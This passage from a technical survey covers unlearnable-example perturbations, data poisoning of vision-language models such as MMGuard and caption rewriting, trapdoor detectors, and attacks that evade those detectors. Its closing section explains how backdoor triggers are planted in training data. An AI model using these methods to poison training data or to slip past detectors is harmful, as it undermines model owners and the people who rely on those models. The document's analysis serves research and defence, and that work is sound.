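At 4/255, a network trained on error-minimising noise is 6.04 points below standard clean training. The training method accounts for 5.15 of those points and the noise for 0.89. In the same experiments, clean accuracy drops by about 1.4 points for each further level of radius. If that continued to 8/255, adversarial training would give about 84% without any noise, so Huang and colleagues' 85% may not contain any effect of the noise at all. (The two groups' training settings differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

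Another of their results is easier to interpret because the training method stayed the same. They kept ρ_a at 8/255 and tripled the designer's bound to 24/255, and the stronger noise lowered accuracy by only six points, to 79%.

Adversarial poisoning lost nearly all its effect at a radius of 1/255, which fits the view that it works through faint features of other classes. By the linear calculation, though, an eight-level pattern should keep half its strength at 4/255. The ordinary noise kept much less, probably because its designers used a surrogate that could rely on fragile details.

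### Robust and stable noise

Robust error-minimising noise, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2022, anticipates adversarial training by including it in the objective:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ min over ‖δ_i‖_∞ ≤ ρ_u of E_t[ max over ‖a_i‖_∞ ≤ ρ_a of L(f_θ(t(x_i + δ_i) + a_i), y_i) ].

The outer two minimisations come from the min-min objective, while the maximum over a_i and the average over random image transformations t are new. The designer looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after a crop and a hostile perturbation. In practice, the designer alternates between training the surrogate for one step on the attacked images and updating the noise against a fresh attack.

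Liu and colleagues tested which of the two updates needs the attack by removing it from one update at a time and measuring clean accuracy after adversarial training.

| Attack included when updating | Time to make the noise | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and noise (the robust method) | 22 hours | 46.72% |
| Noise only | 15 hours | 88.28% |
| Surrogate only | 6 hours | 37.90% |
| Surrogate only, with random changes for the noise (the stable method) | 6 hours | 30.26% |

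The benefit comes entirely from the robust surrogate. Because this surrogate has learned to ignore fragile details, only a pattern that survives an attack can lower its loss, so the noise becomes more robust even when the noise update doesn't include the attack. Including the attack in the update made the result worse and the process slower. Liu and colleagues suspect that the worst-case perturbations are too similar and that the noise overfits to them.

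Their stable error-minimising noise therefore replaces a_i with random values drawn uniformly from −ρ_a to ρ_a, but only in the noise update. The designer averages the gradient over several such draws and several transformations before taking each signed step. With adversarial training at 4/255, classifiers trained on data with this noise reached 20.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 64.50% for clean data, and 37.82% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 66.62% for clean data.

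Both methods assume that ρ_u is larger than ρ_a, and Liu and colleagues state that the problem is solvable only under this condition. The assumption favours the designer, whose noise has to stay faint in published pictures, whereas the trainer's perturbations are never published. A trainer can raise ρ_a to 8/255, as Huang and colleagues did, but this takes more computing time and reduces accuracy somewhat.

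The robust noise also transfers less well between architectures under ordinary training. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports clean CIFAR-10 accuracies of 15.18% for a ResNet-18, 25.57% for a ResNet-50, 41.54% for a DenseNet-121 and 47.68% for a VGG-11.

### Networks that already recognise photographs

All the networks so far started from random weights. In practice, people often take a network already trained on a large collection such as ImageNet, replace its last layer to match the new classes, and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning undoes much of the effect of existing noise. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with all layers free to change during fine-tuning.

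| Training data | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic blocks | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| BAIT, Li and colleagues' own method | 10.18% | 14.40% |

Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights on clean data gave 84.10%, so the transferable noise had almost no effect. That baseline is about ten points below ordinary training from scratch, which suggests that the fine-tuning setup was weak. A better setup might recover more accuracy than these figures show.

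Pretraining changes the order in which features become useful. A network that starts from random weights needs many steps to learn shapes, so a consistent pattern gives it a quicker way to lower the loss. A network that starts from ImageNet weights already has features for hulls and legs, and its last layer only needs to attach labels to them. It can then use the photographed objects to lower the loss early, which leaves less to gain from learning the pattern.

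Li and colleagues tested the role of pretrained weights by replacing a pretrained network's layers with random ones, a few at a time. Clean accuracy after training on the perturbed data fell as they replaced more layers. They also added up how far the weights moved during training. Error-minimising data moved random weights much less than clean data did, but it moved pretrained weights about as far. Accuracy on clean test images rose along with accuracy on the training images, which matters because large movements alone wouldn't show what the network was learning.

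The min-min objective can't easily fix this, because it only asks for a ship with the ship pattern to be classified as a ship. A pretrained surrogate soon does that from the photograph, whatever the pattern is. BAIT (Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets) puts the wrong pattern on the image instead and asks the surrogate to follow the pattern:

min over δ of E[L(f_θ*(x_i + δ_c), c)], with c ≠ y_i,

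where θ* minimises E[L(f_θ(x_i + δ_(y_i)), y_i)].

The lower line is ordinary training on images that each carry their own class's pattern. The upper line lowers the loss when the classifier answers "frog" for a ship with the frog pattern. This uses the previous section's swap test for reliance as an objective. The photograph is evidence against the desired answer, so a pattern can only succeed by overriding it.

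Solving the lower problem completely would take too much computation, so the designer copies the surrogate, trains the copy for one step on correctly matched images, and uses the result to improve the patterns. The wrong class c gets harder over three stages. It is first the class the surrogate most easily confuses with the true one, then a random class, then the least likely class. Using only the first stage gave 23.68% on CIFAR-10, the first two gave 20.60%, and all three gave 14.40%.

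BAIT's gain seems to come more from its objective than from the pretrained surrogate. When Li and colleagues gave the older methods an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate, clean accuracy was still 59.84% for error-minimising noise (down from 61.82%) and 56.08% for robust noise (down from 74.46%). With a randomly initialised surrogate, BAIT held CIFAR-100 accuracy to 22.83%, close to the 20.77% it reached with a pretrained one.

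On CIFAR-100, however, 20.77% is well above the 1% expected from guessing, and clean data gave only 55.73%, so the network still learned a good part of what it could have. The main comparison also uses the same architecture to design the noise and to test it. In separate tests on other architectures, BAIT remained the strongest method, but vision transformers with ImageNet weights were more resistant to unlearnable data in general. Li and colleagues also tried the noise on flowers and on a separate part of ImageNet, where accuracy on clean test images was 24.91% and 24.22%. They list no results for training on clean data, so it is hard to tell how much the noise lowered accuracy.

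### Freezing the early layers

A trainer can also keep some pretrained layers fixed and train only the others. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers. With autoregressive noise, clean accuracy was 12.41% when the last two blocks were frozen and 79.27% when the first two were frozen. With error-minimising noise, the corresponding figures were 43.15% and 64.93%.

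Early layers respond to edges, textures and colours. If they can't change, they can't become detectors for a new kind of noise, and everything later in the network has to work with what they pass on. To see how much noise gets through, Wang and colleagues measured

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖_2 / ‖Φ(x)‖_2,

where Φ(x) is a layer's output for image x. In networks trained from random weights on the perturbed data, this ratio grew from layer to layer. In pretrained networks with frozen early layers, it stayed small throughout.

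They attribute the filtering to a mismatch in spatial frequency. Most of the energy in natural photographs is in gradual changes across the picture, whereas the noise is relatively strong in fine detail. They then pretrained networks with small extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which pushed those layers to extract features useful for recognising objects. Unlearnable data harmed these networks less. This supports their explanation, though other differences between the noise and photographs could also account for the result.

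Noise made by a designer who knows the exact pretrained weights cut clean accuracy to 28%. The same noise left accuracy at 45% or more with other weights for the same architecture. Wang and colleagues dismiss the case where the designer knows the weights as unrealistic. That seems too strong, since many people download the same few sets of weights and a designer could guess among them.

Their own method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, trains the surrogate with the loss

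L(f(x + δ), y) + λ‖G(x + δ) − G_ref(x)‖².

The Gram matrix G records how strongly each pair of channels in the surrogate's early layers responds together, where a channel is the output of one filter across the whole picture. G_ref is the same matrix for a fixed pretrained network given the clean photograph. The penalty keeps the surrogate's early layers close to those of a pretrained network. The designer then updates δ to lower that surrogate's ordinary loss, so the noise has to take a form that such layers let through.

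| Noise on CIFAR-10 | From random weights | ImageNet weights, early layers frozen | Pretraining that strengthens early layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 65.19% | 72.04% |
| Robust error-minimising | 17.25% | 50.42% | 56.23% |
| Shallow Semantic Camouflage | 12.34% | 32.96% | 47.17% |

The best competing method in the middle column gave 46.88%. A stronger version of the special pretraining raised accuracy with camouflaged noise to 55.29%, so better early features still weaken the noise. Wang and colleagues don't compare their method with BAIT. Li and colleagues found that BAIT stayed relatively effective when they froze single early layers, but no published comparison here tests both methods under the same conditions.

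### How countermeasures work

Fine-tuning wasn't invented to defeat unlearnable examples. Other methods were, and Wang and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they act.

Compressing images, filtering them or converting them to grey before training removes detail that the noise depends on but that isn't needed to recognise the objects. These methods take little compute, but their effectiveness depends on where the noise is. For example, removing colour can't remove a pattern of light and dark. BAIT resisted most levels of JPEG compression in Li and colleagues' tests. At the most severe level, clean accuracy rose to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed equally hard, so compression had removed most of the noise and some image detail.

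Several changes to training make the pattern a less reliable predictor of the label. Adversarial training perturbs the pattern at every step, some augmentation methods choose the alterations that raise the loss most, and the linear projection by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removes the directions that predict labels too easily.

Generative methods rebuild each image using a model of what natural images look like. Diffusion models can do this by adding random noise to mask the perturbation, then removing both. Some autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, can separate the perturbation from the picture. Wang and colleagues note that these methods restore images well but need complex models and a lot of other data.

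A trainer with some clean images can also leave the perturbed ones unchanged and repair the network after training, by retraining its last layer or searching for better weights near the current ones.

### What can be guaranteed?

A designer can test only a few of these possibilities and can't change the images after publishing them. The ideal would be a bound that holds for every trainer. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues write the goal as

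Pr[clean accuracy ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − α,

where τ and α should both be small for all learning algorithms. With τ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, a network trained on the data would have at least a 95% chance of scoring no more than 20%.

Certified learnability, which Wang, Xue and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a bound of this type for a restricted set of models. It is an upper limit on a quantile of the clean accuracy of networks in the set, so nearly all of them score below it. Designers can choose perturbations that lower this limit. This is a stronger result than testing four architectures because the set contains infinitely many networks.

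The certificate's usefulness depends on whether the trainer's network belongs to the set it covers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the certified figure can be far below the accuracy someone could reach, and that nobody knows how to ensure that training produces a network in the set without controlling the training. A trainer who starts from ImageNet weights or uses a different architecture may end up with a network outside it. Because the certificate bounds a quantile, some networks in the set may also exceed the certified figure, and a trainer looks for unusually good networks.

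The Bayes-error method by Zhang and colleagues tries to avoid the dependence on a model, because no training method can beat the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, on the data it describes. Their estimate of the probability of label c at image i is

p(c | x_i) = Σ s(x_j, x_i) over images j with label c, divided by Σ s(x_j, x_i) over all j ≠ i,

where s is a similarity that shrinks with distance. The estimated Bayes error is 1 minus the average of the highest probability at each image. If an image's neighbours are 70% ships and 30% frogs, weighted by similarity, it contributes 0.3.

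Small enough steps are guaranteed never to lower this estimate, but they aren't guaranteed to raise it by any minimum amount. The printed proof of this guarantee also has a gap. It requires a gradient that changes smoothly, but the highest probability has a kink wherever two labels tie, and the proof limits the size of the gradient instead of how fast it changes.

A larger difficulty is that, for photographs, the method measures distance by comparing a ResNet-18's features, not pixels, and the designer has to know that feature extractor. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. If 0.2453 were the true Bayes error, nobody could label more than about 75% of the perturbed images correctly, yet pixel changes of eight levels hardly affect what people see. The classes overlap in the ResNet-18's features, but another network can learn features that separate them.

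When all the training images carried Bayes-error perturbations, clean accuracy was 28.12%, which is worse protection than error-minimising noise gives. With half the images perturbed, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% from training on the clean half alone. Adding error-minimising images to the clean half instead raised accuracy to 92.51%. The Bayes-error images therefore harmed the model, much as wrong labels would, though a trainer who noticed them could leave them out. Adversarial training on the fully perturbed data raised accuracy to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, compare this with standard training on clean images, so part of the remaining loss again comes from adversarial training itself.

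## What are these perturbations used for?

How a pattern is used depends mostly on who controls the data and who controls the model. People who publish photographs don't control the models that strangers train on them, so they may add a pattern to keep those models from learning. A drone company can choose both its classifier and the surface of its landing pad, so it can design the pad to suit a trained classifier. The owner of a classifier can plant a pattern during training as a trap for attackers. An outsider who gets altered images into someone else's training set can plant one for their own use.

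### Protecting photographs of faces

In 2021, Huang and colleagues tested whether perturbations could protect people from face recognition. In their scenario, a person perturbs photographs of their own face before posting them, and a company collects the photographs to train a recognition system. The system is then used to identify the person in an ordinary picture taken later.

The experiment protected 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace, a dataset of photographs. The designers computed the noise with a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from another dataset, so they didn't need the rest of WebFace. They then trained an Inception-ResNet, a different architecture, on perturbed photographs of the 50 protected people and clean photographs of the other 10,525. On clean test photographs, it recognised the protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86%.

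Only 0.5% of the people in the training set were protected, but all their training photographs carried the noise, so the result agrees with the earlier experiment on birds. The protection is far from complete. The system still named the person correctly in about one photograph in six, compared with about one in 10,575 by guessing.

Face verification was much harder to prevent. A verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing the features that a network computes for each, so it doesn't need a label for that person. When Huang and colleagues tested the partly protected network on 6,000 pairs of photographs, it still verified the 50 people well, though less well than the others. It had learned from the clean identities to compute features that work for anyone's face. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people, about a quarter of the number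 in WebFace, were enough to train a good feature extractor.

Verification failed only when the whole training set was perturbed. The AUC, the probability that a random pair showing the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair showing different people, then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. No individual can arrange this, because everyone else's photographs must be perturbed too.

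Many real systems could therefore get around the protection. A system that has one clean photograph of a person, perhaps from an identity document, can compare camera images with it, regardless of what the person has posted online.

### Protecting images with text

Vision-language models take a picture and a question as input and answer in text. It is harder to stop them from learning than to stop a classifier trained from random weights, partly because they are already pretrained, and pretraining weakened the effect of most of the noise described in the previous section. They can also learn from the text if only the picture is protected. MMGuard, a system by Zhao and colleagues, therefore adds a perturbation of at most 8/255 to the picture and inserts a few trigger words into the question.

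MMGuard chooses these changes to minimise

λ₁·L_train + λ₂·L_bind.

The first term is the ordinary training loss, as in the min-min objective. The second concerns attention, the set of weights that the model gives to the parts of its input while it writes each word of the answer. In one version, L_bind combines terms of the form

KL(U ‖ A),

averaged over layers, where A is the model's actual attention and U spreads all the attention evenly over a chosen target, such as the trigger words or the most heavily perturbed parts of the picture. Lowering this term steers the surrogate towards the planted patterns when it answers.

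Zhao and colleagues prove that if such a term is at most η, the attention on protected and clean inputs differs by at least 1 − √(η/2) in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The proof assumes that the target is missing from the clean input, so the attention has to go elsewhere. This is true for trigger words, but the proof also counts the perturbed parts of the picture as missing, although a clean picture still has those parts and the model can attend to them. The theorem also gives no bound on accuracy, because a shift in attention doesn't have to make the answer wrong.

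In the most realistic test, the designers used two surrogate models and then fine-tuned five other models on the protected data. The table gives some accuracies on clean questions for the version described above.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on protected data | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, everyday scenes | 54.9% | 60.8% | 54.9% | 100% |
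| Gemma 3, documents | 51.0% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2, mixed reasoning | 49.7% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2, text in photographs | 14.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 9% |

Across the six tasks, most of the drops were between three and eight points, whereas error-minimising noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 70 points. The last row may understate the protection somewhat, because one of the five models scored 0.0% on three tasks before fine-tuning. It probably didn't answer in the expected form, and a data owner doesn't need to stop a model from learning that form. Still, a drop from 82% to 76% is a small loss for a trainer.

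Adding noise to the pictures alone gave unreliable results. On the everyday scenes, it raised Llama's accuracy from 56.6% to 61.4%. That task has only 765 questions, including the ones used for training, so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

The trigger words also make the text worse for people. Three human experts and three language models rated how natural it was on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 2.86 to 2.00. Their average rating of how easily a person could answer the question fell from 2.73 to 2.33. Computing the protection for the 765 questions took 34 minutes on four data-centre GPUs, or nearly three seconds per question.

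A trainer who suspects protection can clean the data first. Cleaning both the pictures and the text reduced the loss of accuracy to less than four points. Adversarial training removed the loss on the everyday scenes, but it lowered accuracy by about 28 points even on clean data, so a trainer would get higher accuracy by using the protected data as it is. Zhao and colleagues don't test models trained from scratch on protected data, and they note that MMGuard can't protect copies already in circulation.

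Another approach changes the captions instead of the pictures. In *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel*, Yi, Zong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on captioned photographs of Donald Trump, then asked it to identify him in 200 others. In their strongest method, a language model rewrites the captions to leave out Trump's name and mention Joe Biden instead.

| Training photographs of Trump | Clean | Error-minimising noise | Targeted adversarial noise | Rewritten captions |
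|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 95% | 98.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 96.5% | 97% | 97.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 90% | 85.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 81% | 64% | 22.5% |

Pixel noise had some effect with 10 or 20 photographs but almost none with 50 or more. It also interfered with the rewritten captions. The model never identified Trump when the 100 photographs had only rewritten captions, but it identified him 81.5% of the time when the experimenters added pixel noise. In a test with other celebrities, accuracy was higher with pixel noise alone than in the clean baseline. For Brad Pitt, it was at least 98.6%, compared with 55.6%.

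The captions work by connecting the face with the wrong name, much as a wrong label would, whereas the perturbations in the rest of the literature give the model a pattern that it can use in place of the face. Yi and colleagues say that the captions contain no false statements, but a caption that names only Biden under a picture of Trump can mislead human readers too. This makes such captions hard to use on a news site or a personal profile.

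### Making objects easier to recognise

To help a finished model recognise objects, Salman and colleagues look for an unadversarial patch p for each class that minimises

E[L(f_θ((1 − T(m))·x + T(m)·T(p)), y)],

where θ stays fixed, m marks the area of the patch, and T places it with a random position, size and rotation, as in the averaging method described earlier. The patch replaces the pixels under it, and no l_p bound limits its colours. The model never trains on the patches, so they aren't shortcuts that it learned from perturbed data.

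The 26.3% gain on ImageNet from a patch covering 5% of the picture is probably relative, since a standard ResNet-50 already labels about three quarters of ImageNet correctly and could not gain 26 points. The patches helped more when Salman and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the patched images. Accuracy was then 31.7 points higher on average than without patches, although neither the model nor the patches had been optimised for these corruptions.

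They also printed four patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to objects and photographed each object from 18 positions with and without its patch. A ResNet-18 recognised the toy racing car in 83% of the pictures with the patch and 22% without it. The other objects gained less. Recognition of the coffee pot, for example, rose from 39% to 56%, a difference of three pictures.

The drone experiment was run only in simulation. A network estimated the landing pad's position from images taken by a camera under the drone, and a controller steered the drone towards that position. Salman and colleagues trained this network on pictures of the pad and then optimised the pad's surface to reduce the network's squared error. The drone landed faster and more reliably on the new pad than on the standard one.

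Salman and colleagues compared the patches with QR codes, which seem a simpler way to tell a machine what an object is. They made a code for each ImageNet class, placed the codes on the images, corrupted the images in the same way and ran a standard QR reader. The codes performed far worse than the patches. A QR reader can use only the code, so it fails once corruption makes the code unreadable, while a classifier can combine a damaged patch with whatever remains visible of the object.

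In another comparison, closer to perturbations in training data, they gave each class a fixed patch of random noise and trained a network on images with these patches, so that it could learn to rely on them. This network did worse under every kind of corruption than the ordinary network did with optimised patches. Here, fitting a patch to features the network already had worked better than teaching it an arbitrary pattern, perhaps because blur and noise easily destroy random detail.

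The benefit depends on putting the right patch on the right object. A patch that strongly pushes a classifier towards "tiger" would probably do so on a dog too, just as the toaster sticker worked beside a banana.

### Trapdoors for attackers

A model's owner can also use a planted pattern to catch attackers. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, call such a pattern a trapdoor. An attacker who wants a small change that makes the model label any image as, say, "stop sign" usually follows the gradient to find it. If the owner has trained the model to label images "stop sign" whenever a certain faint pattern is present, the gradient will tend to lead to that pattern or a similar one. The owner knows how the model responds to the pattern and can watch for that response to detect the attack.

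To protect one label y_t, the owner does the following.

1. Make a small square of random noise δ and blend it into copies of randomly chosen training images with x' = (1 − κ)·x + κ·δ, where κ = 0.1. Pixels outside the square stay the same. No pixel value can change by more than a tenth of the brightness range.
2. Train the model to minimise L(f(x), y) + λ·L(f(x'), y_t), so that it labels clean images correctly and images with the pattern as y_t.
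3. Run many images with the pattern through the model and average their activations g(x'), the values just before the final probabilities. This average, S, is the trapdoor's signature.
4. Flag a new input z if the cosine of the angle between g(z) and S exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Shan and colleagues prove that an input whose activations are close enough to those of a trapdoored image will very probably get the label y_t. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every attack produces such an input, so they tested their detector against six attack methods on models for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most 1.04 percentage points, even though the face model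 had 1,283 trapdoors.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a service that attackers rarely target. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

Removing the trapdoors didn't help attackers much. Shan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the exact trapdoor pattern, trained a copy of the model to stop relying on it, and designed attacks on that copy. The detector missed most of these attacks, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the original model.

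Attacks designed to avoid the signature did much better. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% while keeping the perturbations within the original size limit. The AUC fell to 0.02, which means the detector nearly always rated an attack as less suspicious than an ordinary input. Shan and colleagues, who had given him early access to their code, reported his attacks in their own paper. They responded by comparing a random selection of activations each time and planting several trapdoors per label, and their first results suggested some improvement.

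*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) then attacked a version that ignored a random sample of the activations. The attack has to change the classifier's answer without alerting the detector. If g is the gradient for the classifier and h the gradient for the detector, one form of the method uses the step direction

g − (g·h/‖h‖_2²)·h,

which removes the part of g that would change the detector's score. On CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255, the resulting images evaded detection, as the defence's inventors confirmed.

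These tests show that a trapdoor attracts a search optimized only to change the label, but not one also optimized to avoid the signature. A trapdoor may still catch attackers who use standard tools, but an owner can't count on it against someone who knows how it works. *Trap-MID* (2024) has since used trapdoors against model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training images from a model. The trapdoors are meant to lead the reconstruction towards misleading images.

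### Backdoors and marks

Trapdoors use the same training method as backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and gives them all a chosen label. The resulting model works normally on clean images but outputs the chosen label when the trigger is present. A trapdoor differs mainly in who knows the pattern and what they intend to do with it.

A trapdoored model therefore has the same vulnerability as a backdoored one. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, adding the pattern to an image produced the protected label at least 97% of the time. The owner has to keep the pattern secret and can't safely run the model without the detector. A buyer who inspects such a model may be unable to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which looks for backdoors by comparing labels, is designed for models in which only a minority of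 labels have triggers, and it found none of the trapdoors in models that protected every label.

Data owners can also use this dependence to trace the use of their data rather than prevent learning. Zhao and colleagues mention methods that mark images before publication so that the owner can later test a suspect model for the mark. This can provide evidence that someone used the data, but the model still benefits from training on the data. Huang and colleagues reject backdoors as a form of protection because a backdoored model is still accurate on clean images.

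### What each use requires

| Use | Visibility | Coverage | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data | Faint enough that people still want to publish the image | Nearly all training images of the person or class | Should be low |
| Unadversarial patch | Can be obvious | Every object that the model should recognise; no training images | Unchanged, because the model is the same |
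| Trapdoor | Small enough for an attacker's search to find easily | Some training images for each protected label | Should stay high |
| Backdoor | Has to escape inspection of the training data | Some training images | Should stay high |

The hardest requirement for protection is perturbing enough of the training images. A model can learn a trapdoor or a backdoor from some images and the normal task from the rest, but protection has to stop it from learning the normal task at all.

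Protection that fails for this reason can still leave the model open to manipulation. The trigger experiment showed that class-wise patterns can control a network's predictions even when its clean accuracy stays high. If many people protected their photographs with the same published class patterns, a company that trained on a mixture of protected and clean images could end up with an accurate model that anyone who knows the patterns can mislead. Sample-wise noise should carry less of this risk because it doesn't provide one ready-made pattern that works as a trigger for a whole class.
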